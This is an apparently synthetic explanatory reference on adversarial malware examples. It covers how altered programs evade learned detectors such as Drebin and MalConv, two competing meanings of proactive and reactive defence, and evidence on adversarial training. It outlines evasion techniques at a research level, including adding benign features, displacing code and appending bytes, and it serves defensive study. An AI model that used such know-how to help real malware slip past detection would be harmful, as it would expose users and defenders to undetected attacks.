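# Proactive and Reactive Defences Against Adversarial Malware: Definitions, Trade-offs and Evaluation Criteria

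## What is an adversarial malware example?

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom, spying on a user or taking over a machine. Antivirus products long recognised it mainly by signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known malicious files. Signatures are slow to write, and malware authors can get round them by encrypting or repacking a program. There is also too much malware to analyse by hand. The security company Kaspersky detected 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020, and *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites this figure to explain why vendors turned to machine learning. A learned detector is a statistical model fitted to a large collection of malicious and harmless programs, and it can flag files that no analyst has examined.

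An adversarial malware example is a malicious program that an attacker has altered so that a learned detector labels it benign, while the program still does its harm. This kind of attack is called evasion. It changes the input to a trained detector, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data. Defenders can build a proactive defence in advance from attacks they anticipate or simulate, or build and update a reactive defence from attacks they have observed.

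### From file to verdict

An Android app arrives as an APK file, a zipped archive that contains, among other things, a manifest listing the app's permissions and components, and a file of compiled code. Drebin, a detector that appears throughout the research on evasion, analyses the app without running it. According to *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), Drebin extracts strings from the manifest and the code that identify requested permissions, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses. Each possible string is one feature, with the value 1 if the string is present and 0 if it is absent. This process, called feature extraction, turns the app into a long vector x of ones and zeros.

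The model then turns the vector into a score. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, a model that learns one weight per feature and adds up the weights of the features present:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Features with positive weights count as evidence of malware, and those with negative weights count as evidence against it. The classifier labels a sample as malware if its score f(x) is at least the threshold τ, and as benign otherwise. In Drebin's basic form, τ is zero.

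Other detectors follow the same sequence with different inputs. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program by 2,568 numbers drawn from its headers, strings, digital signature and parser warnings. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes the raw bytes and learns its own features. All of these rely on static analysis, which inspects a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment and records its behaviour. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that dynamic analysis handles encrypted or obfuscated code better, but that static analysis is more widely used because it is faster and uses fewer resources.

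### Three rates, and why false alarms set the terms

Two rates describe a detector in ordinary use, and a third describes an attack on it:

- detection rate = malicious programs flagged ÷ all malicious programs tested
- false-positive rate = benign programs flagged ÷ all benign programs tested
- attack success rate = detected malicious programs that escape once altered ÷ all detected malicious programs that the attacker altered

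Lowering the detection threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless programs, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. For example, the model released with EMBER2024 detects 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026).

The third rate needs care because papers use different denominators. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), an attack on MalConv, uses an "evasion rate", the percentage of malicious samples that evade the network. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious programs, and 45 of those 90 escape after alteration. The attack success rate is 50% (45 of 90). If the ten programs missed at the start are still missed, the evasion rate is 55% (55 of 100), which includes ten misses that the attack didn't cause.

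Vendors must keep false positives very low because nearly everything a detector scans is harmless. If 1,000 of a million files are malicious, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 950 malicious files and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are wrong. Google (2026) says its Play Protect service scans over 350 billion apps a day. At that volume, even one false positive per 100,000 scans would mean some 3.5 million wrong flags daily, although many of those scans must repeat the same apps.

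The tolerable false-positive rate depends on how many files are scanned and who reads the alarms. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a detector of malicious Python packages gave the maintainers of the public package index 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 true ones a day at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A company that checked 584 packages could run the same detector at 10% and face 1.24 false alarms a day. Consumer antivirus is held to a stricter standard. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026) tolerates ten false alarms in its whole set of clean files before it penalises a product. Vendors therefore set a conservatively high detection threshold, as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. This makes evasion easier, because an attacker doesn't have to lower a malicious program's score as far to get below the threshold.

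### Evasion as an optimisation problem

One can state the attacker's task as a search for the smallest permitted change that brings the score below the threshold. Writing δ for the change to the feature vector, and ‖δ‖ for its size:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) < τ, with δ among the permitted changes

*Adversarial Patterns* (Bhusal and Rastogi, 2022), a survey of Android detectors, gives essentially this formula. For binary features, the natural measure of a change's size is the number of features altered.

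Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) argue in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that a sample that only just crosses the detector's threshold is a poor one for the attacker, because the defender can catch it again by adjusting the threshold slightly. Their attacker instead fixes a maximum distance from the original program and minimises the detector's score within it. Raising that maximum step by step shows how quickly a detector degrades, which is the idea behind the security evaluation curves that many later papers plot.

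Neither version has an answer until somebody specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Knowledge runs between two poles. A white-box attacker knows the features, the model and its learned parameters, and so can compute the effect of any change before making it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, which may be a numerical score or, less helpfully, a bare verdict. Such an attacker often trains a surrogate, a model of his own that imitates the target, and attacks that instead. ("Grey-box" usually means something in between, though Aryal, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, reserve it for an attacker who knows summary figures such as the model's accuracy.)

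The white-box case is seldom realistic, but Demontis and colleagues include it because it sets an upper limit on the damage that less informed attackers could do. They also tested the opposite extreme by running malware through a commercial obfuscation tool, which scrambles code without taking the detector into account. Detection never fell below 90% at a 1% false-positive rate, so heavily altering malware is not by itself enough to evade detection.

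### Feature space and problem space

The formulas above change a vector, but an attacker has to deliver a program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors the model receives, from the problem space, which contains the real programs those vectors come from. Feature extraction turns a program into a vector, but there is generally no way to turn a vector back into a program.

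Turning a modified feature vector back into a working program is difficult for several reasons. Many different programs share one vector, since a feature such as "calls this function" does not record where the call occurs or what it is for. Some vectors match no working program. For example, Android requires an app to declare the permissions it uses, so a vector that keeps a protected function call but drops the matching permission describes an app that fails when it runs. Feature extraction is also not differentiable, so there is no gradient to indicate which edit to the file would produce the desired change in the vector. An attacker therefore has to change the program, extract the features again and check the result. An edit made to change one feature usually changes others too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

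Adversarial examples are easier to make for images, where most research on them began. Pixel values are close to continuous, the features are the pixels themselves, and the main constraint is that a person should not notice the difference. Malware differs in three ways, according to Li and colleagues: it has no standard set of features; its features are often discrete and its files highly structured, so an arbitrary change may leave a program that does not execute; and any useful change must preserve the malicious function. Nobody can check that last condition by eye, the way they can check an image. However, a program can carry a good deal of extra material that never runs and that no user sees, which gives the attacker a freedom that images do not. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore regard a cap on the size of the change as less relevant to attacks on real programs.

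An attack that succeeds in feature space shows a weakness in the model, but it is only indirect evidence that real malware could evade detection. In 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues counted roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning, and many of those 40 worked only in feature space. But real apps can also be altered to evade detection. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of Android apps that evaded the malware detector Drebin, taking a few minutes per app on average, under explicit conditions on what an altered app must still do and how plausible it must look.

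### How a dozen changes defeat a linear detector

A two-feature example shows why a linear score is easy to change. Let feature A be a permission common in malware, with weight +2, and feature B a component common in harmless apps, with weight −1.5. Let b be −1 and the threshold zero. A malicious app with A but not B scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the detector flags it. Adding B lowers the score to 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, which counts as benign. The app still has A and whatever harmful behaviour A supports, but the detector adds B's weight to the score even though B is irrelevant to what A does. If the vendor had raised the threshold to 0.8 to flag fewer harmless apps, the original score would have exceeded it by 0.2 instead of 1, and a much weaker feature than B would have been enough to evade detection.

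With more features, adding any one of them still changes the score by that feature's weight, whatever else the app contains. A white-box attacker who can only add features therefore starts with those that have the most negative weights and stops when the total reduction in score exceeds the margin. In Biggio and colleagues' terms, the gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so the best direction is the same from every starting point. A vector with a million entries may give the attacker thousands of useful changes to choose from, compared with one when there are only two features.

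Bhusal and Rastogi ran this attack on a reduced version of the Drebin data, with 12,000 benign and 550 malicious apps. They trained a linear support vector machine and report an accuracy of 95.04% and an F1 score (combining the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct) of 89.09%. The attack only added features, changing one at a time from 0 to 1. They report that accuracy fell by half after about 12 changes.

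"Accuracy" cannot be the right word here. Malware makes up 4.4% of the data, so a detector that labelled every app benign would be right 95.6% of the time. Because the attack alters only malicious apps, it could lower overall accuracy by about 4.4 percentage points at most. SecML's *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the software library that Bhusal and Rastogi used, has the same numbers of apps and the same two scores to the second decimal, but there 95.04% is the detection rate at a 2% false-positive rate. The malware detection rate is therefore what fell by half. The tutorial also runs its attack on just ten malicious apps, half of which escape detection after fewer than ten changes. If Bhusal and Rastogi kept that setting, their result rests on ten apps. The result is a good illustration of the attack but weak as a measurement, and the attack took place entirely in feature space.

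Demontis and colleagues found stronger evidence for the same conclusion using the fuller Drebin collection of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, averaging their results over ten random splits. When an attacker with perfect knowledge changed two features, the standard detector's detection rate at 1% false positives dropped to 60%. The rate dropped because the detector concentrated its weight on a few features. In the worst case, a single change lowered the score by about 2.5 on average. Biggio and colleagues also evaded non-linear support vector machines and neural networks by recomputing the gradient at every step, instead of reading it once from the weights as an attacker can with a linear model.

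### The deployment cycle

Defenders train a malware detector on collected programs, release it to devices or servers, and keep updating it. According to He et al., vendors monitor the deployed detector's performance, add selected newly identified malware to the database, and either retrain the model periodically or adjust it continuously as samples arrive.

The loop would be necessary even if nobody attacked the model. Malware and harmless programs both change over time, so a training set gradually stops representing the files the detector has to classify. This is known as concept drift. Joyce and colleagues designed EMBER2024 to account for it. They collected files over 64 weeks, using the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, so that a model is tested on programs newer than any it learned from.

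They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products flagged when the files first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with many products at once. At least 30 days later, enough products detected the files for them to be labelled malicious. These may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense, because whoever wrote them may never have had a learned model in mind, but they show the delay in the cycle. A defence can act before release, through the training data, features or model; while the detector runs, by screening what comes in; or at the update, after somebody has recognised a miss. Updating allows the detector to be trained on real attacks, but only on those that somebody has recognised. An altered program that nobody identifies as malware cannot enter the next training set as malware, and might even be included as harmless software.

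## What do "proactive" and "reactive" mean?

Researchers use "proactive" and "reactive" in two senses, so the same defence can be proactive in one sense and reactive in the other. The first is about whether the defender learned from anticipated attacks (proactive) or observed ones (reactive). The second is about the stage at which the defence acts. In this sense, a proactive defence changes how the model learns, while a reactive one screens or transforms inputs once the model is running.

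Suppose a vendor finds evasive malware in circulation and retrains its detector on the samples. The retraining is reactive in the first sense and proactive in the second.

### The two arms races

The first sense comes from research on security classifiers in general. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in April 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) contrasted reactive and proactive versions of the arms race between an attacker and the designer of a classifier. Earlier researchers had often simulated attacks on their own systems, but each used methods made for one application. Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned the practice into a general procedure and gave examples from spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection.

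In the reactive race, the attacker first studies the deployed classifier and alters samples until they evade it. The designer then analyses those samples and updates the classifier, usually by retraining it on them or by adding features that help detect the new trick. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a spammer who discovers that a filter blocks the word "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead. The designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter, which now treats "che4p" as a sign of spam. The spammer then looks for another spelling, and the cycle repeats.

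Both that chapter and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describe a longer example, image spam. In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters couldn't read it. Designers responded with character-recognition software and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat both measures, and designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, though the 2014 chapter calls the reason debatable. The filters may have helped, but images also took longer to generate than text and used more bandwidth.

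In the proactive race, the designer plays both sides before release:

1. Set out a threat model for an attacker who might target the classifier.
2. Work out the best attack available to such an attacker, and use it to generate samples.
3. Add those samples to the test data, or to the training data if the attacker could tamper with it, and measure how much worse the classifier performs.
4. If the damage is serious, devise a countermeasure, then repeat the process on the new design before deploying it.

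Biggio and colleagues describe the first three steps as a what-if analysis. A designer who had applied them to image spam would have tested the character-recognition filter on noisy images before relying on it. The fourth step is conditional, so a proactive process can end without a new defence if the designer concludes that the simulated attack does little harm or that the risk is acceptable.

These papers claim that the proactive approach slows the reactive race, because an attacker should need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness in a classifier designed this way. It does not end the race, because a designer can simulate only the attacks that somebody has thought of. The 2014 chapter concedes that the approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. It also notes that, in certain abstract models, a purely reactive defender using a suitable online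 learning method can compete with a proactive one.

### From a way of designing to a list of defences

In the 2014 papers, "proactive" and "reactive" mainly describe how a designer works. Biggio and Roli extended the terms to the defences, defining reactive defences as those meant to counter past attacks and proactive defences as those meant to prevent future ones.

Biggio and Roli list three reactive defences. The first is to detect new attacks promptly. To do this, defenders can share information or run honeypots, which are services left vulnerable on purpose to collect fresh spam and malware. The second is to retrain the classifier frequently on newly collected data, adding new features where necessary. The third is to have experts check the classifier's decisions against the training data and the true labels. All three depend on people and a supply of recent samples, although Biggio and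 Roli recommend automating part of the work with software that detects drift in the data.

Biggio and Roli divide proactive defences into two groups. Security by design means building a system to withstand an attacker who already knows how it works. It includes learning methods that account for manipulation, such as retraining on simulated attacks, and methods that reject any input too far from the training data. Security by obscurity means withholding information from an attacker who has to probe the system to learn about it. Examples include randomising the classifier's output, denying access to the real model, using a combination of classifiers that is hard to reverse-engineer, and detecting the probing itself. Biggio and Roli are cautious about this second group. For example, an attacker can use a surrogate model to get round defences that hide the gradient the attacker would follow.

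Including obscurity slightly changed how the term "proactive" was used. The 2014 journal paper introduced the proactive race as part of security by design, which it contrasted with secrecy. By 2017, a defence based on secrecy could also count as proactive if the designer put it in place to prevent future attacks.

Retraining can be proactive or reactive, depending on where the training samples come from. Biggio and Roli credit Dalvi and colleagues (2004) with the first classifier built to resist evasion, describe it as iteratively retrained on simulated attacks, and classify it as proactive. Retraining on newly captured attacks is reactive, even though the learning algorithm could be identical.

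Detection also appears on both lists, but on the reactive list it means discovering that a new kind of attack is in circulation, while on the proactive list it means equipping the classifier to recognise a suspicious input. Biggio and Roli cite Transcend, a system that detects concept drift in malware classifiers, for both purposes. They mention it once among tools that help defenders decide when to retrain and again among methods that reject unfamiliar samples.

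### Training or inference

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), a survey of attacks and defences in image recognition, uses the second sense. Here, proactive defences aim to build models that are inherently resistant to small changes in the input. Reactive defences leave the model unchanged and act before the input reaches it. Some try to detect adversarial inputs, usually to discard them, while others transform every input in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. A third class, obfuscation, hides sensitive properties of the model, such as its gradients. Biggio and Roli would call most of these defences proactive.

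The survey's catalogue lists 22 defences as reactive, of which 15 are detectors and seven are input transformations. Few, if any, would be reactive in the first sense. For example, Gong, Wang and Ku's detector is a separate neural network that distinguishes ordinary images from adversarial ones. They trained it on adversarial images they had generated with three published attack algorithms. Because this did not require capturing an attack in use, the detector is proactive by Biggio and Roli's test. Serban and colleagues list MagNet, another defence for image classifiers, as a reactive detector, but Biggio and Roli cite it among proactive methods that reject unfamiliar inputs.

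The stage at which a defence acts is not always clear either. Serban and colleagues define reactive defences as those that leave the model unchanged, yet they list as reactive a detector that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier and trains the classifier to use it. They list Defence-GAN as proactive, among defences that use generative models, although it leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces each incoming image with a similar one from its generative model. A division by stage would put Defence-GAN with the input transformations.

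*SoK*, by Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), reviews 98 publications on attacks and defences for network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic. It explicitly places proactive defences in the model's training phase and reactive defences in its inference phase, when the deployed model classifies live data. They credit this division to a survey of deep learning by Yuan and colleagues, published in a journal in 2019. Their proactive examples are adversarial training, regularisation (which restrains the learning process) and defensive distillation (which trains a second model on the first one's output probabilities to make it less sensitive to variations in the data). Their reactive examples include removing noise from inputs, simplifying features and accepting only predictions made with high confidence. The last of these acts on the model's output, so their reactive class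 is wider than that of Serban and colleagues, whose reactive defences all act before the input reaches the model.

The first sense appears in the same section of the review, just before the division by stage. Vitorino and colleagues advise organisations to search "proactively" for vulnerabilities by simulating attacks, and they illustrate the advice with a diagram that contrasts the arms race with security by design. This sense differs from the division by stage, though the two are easy to confuse. An organisation that follows the advice might respond to a simulated attack by installing an input filter, which is reactive under the division by stage.

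Both senses depend on whether a defence comes before or after an event, but the event differs. In the first sense, it is the defender's discovery of an attack. In the second, it is the end of training, after which a defence can only deal with inputs as they arrive. The second sense probably suited image recognition because researchers there tested defences mainly on attacks they had generated themselves. If they had sorted defences by whether the attacks were observed or simulated, almost all of them would have been proactive. In malware detection, vendors collect real attacks all the time, and many defences fall into each category.

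The ambiguity can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Vitorino and colleagues warn that reactive defences do not fully protect the model behind them. They mean filters and confidence checks, but a reader used to the first sense would take the warning as a criticism of retraining on captured attacks. Biggio and Roli say that in some applications reactive strategies can be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones. They mean activities such as retraining, but a reader used to the second sense would take this as support for input filters.

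### Usage in malware research

Malware researchers often use the first sense. Rathore, Nandanwar and colleagues (2023) describe their work on Android malware as a "proactive adversary-aware framework". They built 36 detection models by combining two kinds of static feature with 18 classification algorithms, then designed two evasion attacks to test them. This follows the proactive cycle because the researchers attacked their own models before a real attacker did.

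Bhusal and Rastogi's survey of Android detectors is harder to classify, partly because they changed the relevant passage between the March 2022 and April 2024 versions. In the March 2022 version, which is discussed here, a reactive strategy detects an attack, then retrains and evaluates the model, which matches the reactive race. Proactive defences, they write, "can theoretically withstand any possible future attacks". This claim is much stronger than that of Biggio and colleagues, who expect only to delay the attacker and acknowledge that simulation leaves out whatever the designer does not know.

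The survey's next sentence describes removing noise from adversarial examples before the model receives them as a natural defence strategy. If Bhusal and Rastogi mean this as an example of a proactive defence, they agree with Biggio and Roli's test, since a defender can install such a filter before any attack, but disagree with Serban and colleagues and with Vitorino and colleagues, who class input cleaning as reactive. It is difficult to be sure, because a sentence describing the proactive cycle of simulating the adversary and designing countermeasures comes directly after the definition of a reactive strategy. The March 2022 wording is therefore good evidence for how Bhusal and Rastogi understood "reactive", but weak evidence for how they understood "proactive".

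### Six defences under both definitions

The table labels six common kinds of defence under each definition. If a label under the first definition depends on how the defence came about, the table gives the condition.

| Defence | First sense: source of the attacks | Second sense: stage |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on simulated samples | Proactive | Proactive |
| Retraining on captured samples | Reactive | Proactive |
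| Detector of adversarial inputs | Proactive if built from simulated attacks; reactive if built from captured ones | Reactive |
| Input purification | Proactive if installed in anticipation; reactive if added after an attack | Reactive |
| Monitoring of query histories | Proactive if installed before anyone has seen probing | Reactive |
| Rejection of drifting samples | Proactive as a screen; reactive when it leads to retraining on attacks it has caught | Reactive as a screen; the retraining is proactive |

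Only adversarial training on simulated samples counts as proactive under both definitions, whatever its history. The defender generates altered malware and trains on it before release, so the attacks are simulated and the defence acts during training. The two definitions may have coexisted for so long because the label is correct under either one in papers that use adversarial training as their main example of a proactive defence.

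Retraining on captured samples uses the same mechanism with different data. Under the first definition, it is the standard reactive defence, because the defender waits for an attack and learns from it. Under the second, it counts as proactive because it changes the model through training. A vendor that retrains its detector a month after an outbreak would then have a "proactive" defence, which is far from the ordinary meaning of the word.

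A detector of adversarial inputs runs alongside the main classifier to identify files that an attacker has altered. It works on incoming files, so it is always reactive under the second definition. Under the first, it is proactive if the defender trained it on examples from their own attack program, and reactive if they trained it on evasive malware that analysts had found in circulation.

Input purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the main classifier scores the file. For malware, a simple version might delete unused bytes appended to the end of a program. One vendor could install this filter because its engineers expect attackers to pad files with harmless-looking material. Another could install the same filter after finding padded malware on customers' machines. In the first sense, the filter is proactive for the vendor that expected the attack and reactive for the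 vendor that had already seen it, whereas in the second sense it is reactive for both.

This example shows that nobody can apply the first definition by inspecting the software alone, because it depends on the history of the design, which papers don't always report. The second definition needs only a diagram of the system, but the diagram does not show which attacks the defender had in mind. That is important for judging the defence, because a filter modelled on one captured attack may fail against the next variation, and one modelled on a simulated attack may fail against real attackers who behave differently.

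Query monitoring is hard to classify for a different reason. A black-box attacker may submit many slightly altered versions of one file. The defender can record recent submissions and look for such a series, as MalProtect, a defence for malware detectors, does. Biggio and Roli list detection of probing as proactive, even though the monitor responds to an attack in progress and so is reactive in the everyday sense. Their test supports this classification because it depends on which attacks the designer knew about when building the defence, not on what the monitor detects once it is running. If the vendor added the monitor only after catching somebody probing its detector, the monitor would be reactive.

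Rejection of drifting samples involves two steps. First, a detector identifies files that look unlike its training data and withholds an ordinary verdict. The designer can set this rule from the training data alone, expecting that some evasive files will look unfamiliar, so the screen is proactive in the first sense even though nobody has simulated a particular attack. Analysts may then examine the rejected files, label them and add them to the training set. This step is reactive in the first sense if the files turn out to be attacks. In the second sense, the screen is reactive because it acts at inference, and the retraining is proactive. If a paper applies one label to the whole process, readers have to guess which step it describes.

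Drift also differs from attack, since harmless apps and ordinary malware change too. Retraining on drifting files keeps the detector up to date, but it counts as a reactive defence only to the extent that the files include attempts at evasion. "Proactive" and "reactive" concern attacks on the detector itself, so ordinary training on malware that has already been collected, which every learned malware detector needs, does not make a detector a reactive defence.

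### Two questions that settle a case

Two questions are enough to classify a defence under either definition:

- Did the defender build it from observed attacks, or from simulated or anticipated ones?
- Does it act at training or at inference?

Whether a defence uses simulated or observed attacks is independent of whether it applies at training or at inference, and all four combinations exist. Adversarial training uses simulated attacks at training, while retraining on captured malware uses observed attacks, also at training. Gong, Wang and Ku's detector works at inference and is based on simulated attacks. The signatures that blocked known spam images also worked at inference but were based on observed attacks, which makes them reactive in both senses.

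A defence can be partly reactive and partly proactive. For example, a vendor might capture one evasive program, generate a thousand variations of it, and retrain its detector on all of them. The update is reactive because the captured program is an observed attack, and proactive because the variations simulate what the attacker might try next. A single label would hide that the update's value depends on both the capture and the quality of the simulation. An attack known only from a research paper counts as simulated, because the defender has to generate the samples and has no evidence that anyone has used the technique against a working detector.

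This reference uses "proactive" and "reactive" in the first sense throughout. To describe the stage at which a defence acts, it uses "training-time" or "inference-time", even when discussing papers that use "proactive" and "reactive" for that purpose.

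## Does training on simulated attacks protect a detector?

Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on simulated attacks, is the most common way to build a proactive defence for a malware detector. It can give strong protection against attacks that resemble the simulated ones. Protection against other attacks varies greatly between experiments, depending largely on whether the training examples covered the changes the new attacker makes.

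### The min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters θ (for a linear detector, its weights and constant) to make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces each program x with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in P(x) ]

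P(x) is the set of every version of x that the defender thinks an attacker could make. The inner step searches this set for the version with the highest loss, which for malware is the version the current model scores as most harmless. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that version.

Defenders usually train on unaltered programs too, so that the model doesn't forget them. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, applied the method to detectors that read a program's raw bytes. They minimised λ times the loss on altered programs plus (1 − λ) times the loss on the originals. A common choice for λ is 0.5, which gives the two equal weight.

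One training round goes as follows:

1. Take a small batch of programs from the training data.
2. For some of them, search the permitted changes for a version that the current model gets wrong.
3. Compute the loss on the altered and the unaltered programs, and adjust θ to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

The last step distinguishes adversarial training from adversarial retraining, a simpler method in which the defender uses an attack to generate a set of examples and adds them to the training data.

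The earlier two-feature detector has weights of +2 for A and −1.5 for B and a constant of −1. If the defender assumes that attackers can add only B, the inner step adds B to a malicious app that has only A, and the score falls from 1 to −0.5. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−f)) for malware, and a step size of 1, the outer step raises the constant and the weight of each feature present by 0.62. The weights become 2.62 and −0.88, and the constant becomes −0.38. The altered app now scores about 1.4, so the detector catches it.

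The update also causes a false alarm, because a harmless app with both A and B now scores 1.4 too. Harmless apps in the batch would push the weights back, but training cannot separate two apps with identical vectors, so the defender would need features that differ between them.

The updated detector can also miss attacks that P(x) leaves out. Suppose a third feature, C, has a weight of −2.5, and the defender wrongly assumed that attackers could not add it. Training never altered that weight, so a malicious app with A and C scores 2.62 − 2.5 − 0.38 = −0.26 and still evades detection. If P(x) had included C, the inner step would have added it, and the outer step would have raised its weight.

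P(x) therefore encodes the defender's guess about the attacker. A defender who sets a limit of 50 changed features assumes the attacker will not exceed it, and one who only allows features to be added assumes the attacker will not rewrite existing code. The search method is also a guess. With thousands of features, defenders cannot try every permitted combination, so they use a shortcut, such as following the gradient. The model may stay weak against permitted changes that the shortcut never reaches.

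### What happens when the guess is wrong

In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, an early study, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) show how much the guess can matter. They used a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and follows a branch after each test until it reaches a verdict. They described each site by 124 features, such as the length of its address and the number of scripts. Over 40 days they collected 17,091 distinct malicious sites, and used four times as many harmless ones.

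The attacker knows the tree and has two algorithms, F1 and F2, for getting past it. F1 starts at the malicious verdict, goes back to the last test before it and changes the tested feature so that the site takes the other branch. It repeats this until the site reaches a harmless verdict. F2 compares the site with every path that ends in a harmless verdict and tries the one that needs the fewest changes. Both can make only changes that leave the attack working, so they can't set the script count to zero for a site that depends on a script. Against the undefended tree, F1 made the detector miss 87.6% of malicious sites and F2 89.1%, with six or seven features changed on average.

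The attacker and defender can both adapt over several rounds. In what Xu and colleagues call full adaptation, the attacker trains a new model on the manipulated sites after each round, then starts the next round from a random mixture of the versions made so far and attacks the newest model. The defender simulates the same process on separate data and keeps the model from every round. The final detector flags a site if either the original tree or a majority of all the models flags it.

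The table gives the share of malicious sites missed when both sides used full adaptation and the defender had trained for eight rounds.

| Defender's algorithm | Attacker's algorithm | Missed after one attacker round | Missed after nine attacker rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | F1 | 3.68% | 7.97% |
| F2 | F2 | 4.40% | 9.91% |
| F1 | F2 | 59.68% | 70.01% |
| F2 | F1 | 48.16% | 27.01% |

A defender who guessed the algorithm correctly stopped nearly all the attacks. One who guessed wrongly did better than a defender with no protection, but usually missed about half or more of the malicious sites. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the features F1 changes most often are largely different from those F2 changes most often.

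A wrong guess about the attacker's adaptation strategy did much less harm, provided the defender used full adaptation. When both sides used F1 and the attacker took one round, a defender using full adaptation missed 3.7% to 5.0% of malicious sites, whichever of three strategies the attacker followed. A defender who built each round only on the previous one missed 22.5% to 25.8%.

Xu and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their further claim that a defender can use proactive training without worrying about side effects. With no attack, the false-positive rate rose from 0.14% to between 0.20% and 0.93%, depending on the set-up. The reported rates are even higher during an attack, for example 3.62% compared with 0.39% without one. This is hard to explain, because the attacks leave harmless sites unchanged and the detector is the same. The detection results are more coherent, but they come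 from altered feature vectors, not working websites.

### Four defences against twelve attacks

By 2019 researchers had proposed several ways to harden neural networks, mostly for images. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) tested four of them on Android malware: adversarial training, distillation, ensembles of three networks, and random feature nullification, which switches off a random set of features during training and use.

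Only adversarial training gave significant robustness. The strongest gradient attacks still had a 100% evasion rate against distillation and the ensemble. Random nullification made some attacks less effective, but the detector then missed 85.6% of unmodified malware.

The benefit of adversarial training depended on the attack. Podschwadt and Takabi trained a detector on examples from a gradient method that rounds its results to ones and zeros, and that method's evasion rate fell from 100% to 7.8%. For JSMA, which adds one influential feature at a time, the rate fell from 100% to 27.5%. For MalGAN, which uses a neural network to generate the altered vectors, it fell only from 77.1% to 62.5%. An attack that removes features typical of malware still succeeded every time. Their main threat model assumed that attackers could only add features, so it did not cover this attack.

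These numbers are rough. The undefended results match those that Podschwadt and Takabi report for a set of 398 apps, half of them malicious. They used a quarter of the set for testing, so the comparison seems to rest on about 50 malicious apps, and a single app shifts a rate by two percentage points. The attacks also altered only feature vectors. Still, the pattern agrees with their conclusion that adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training.

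### Training on working programs

Lucas and colleagues avoided the feature-space problem by altering real Windows programs. They used three attacks, all with full knowledge of the model:

- In-place replacement rewrites instructions as equivalent ones without moving them.
- Displacement moves code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- The Kreuk attack, named after its first author, appends bytes chosen to look harmless to the end of the file.

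Generating the attacks was initially too slow for training. In earlier work, an in-place replacement attack took 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data (an epoch) needed 55,000 batches with four altered programs in each, so at that speed it would have taken about 31 years of computing. Lucas and colleagues improved the code, limited each attack to a few iterations and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers, which reduced the time per epoch to between one and ten days.

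MalConv, the raw-byte detector, was tested on 100 malicious programs that were not in its training data, and each attack was repeated five times. An attack counted as successful if the program's score fell below the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate. In the best cases, training against an attack reduced its success rate from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place replacement and from 84% to 30% for the Kreuk attack.

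The search in the inner step was essential. When Lucas and colleagues trained on programs with random displacements, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on displacements chosen to fool the model. Random in-place changes gave no protection. But the search did not have to be thorough. One iteration of displacement during training reduced the attack's success to 30%, and ten iterations reduced it to 9% but took more than three times as long per program. Defenders can therefore gain much of the protection against a strong attack by training on a weaker version of it.

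Training on stronger examples sometimes made the detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk examples that enlarged the file by up to 5%, detection of ordinary malware at the 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 96% to 17%. The Kreuk attack also succeeded more often than before, because the new detection threshold was so high that attackers could easily get below it. Displacement training did much less damage, and detection of ordinary malware stayed at 95% or slightly above.

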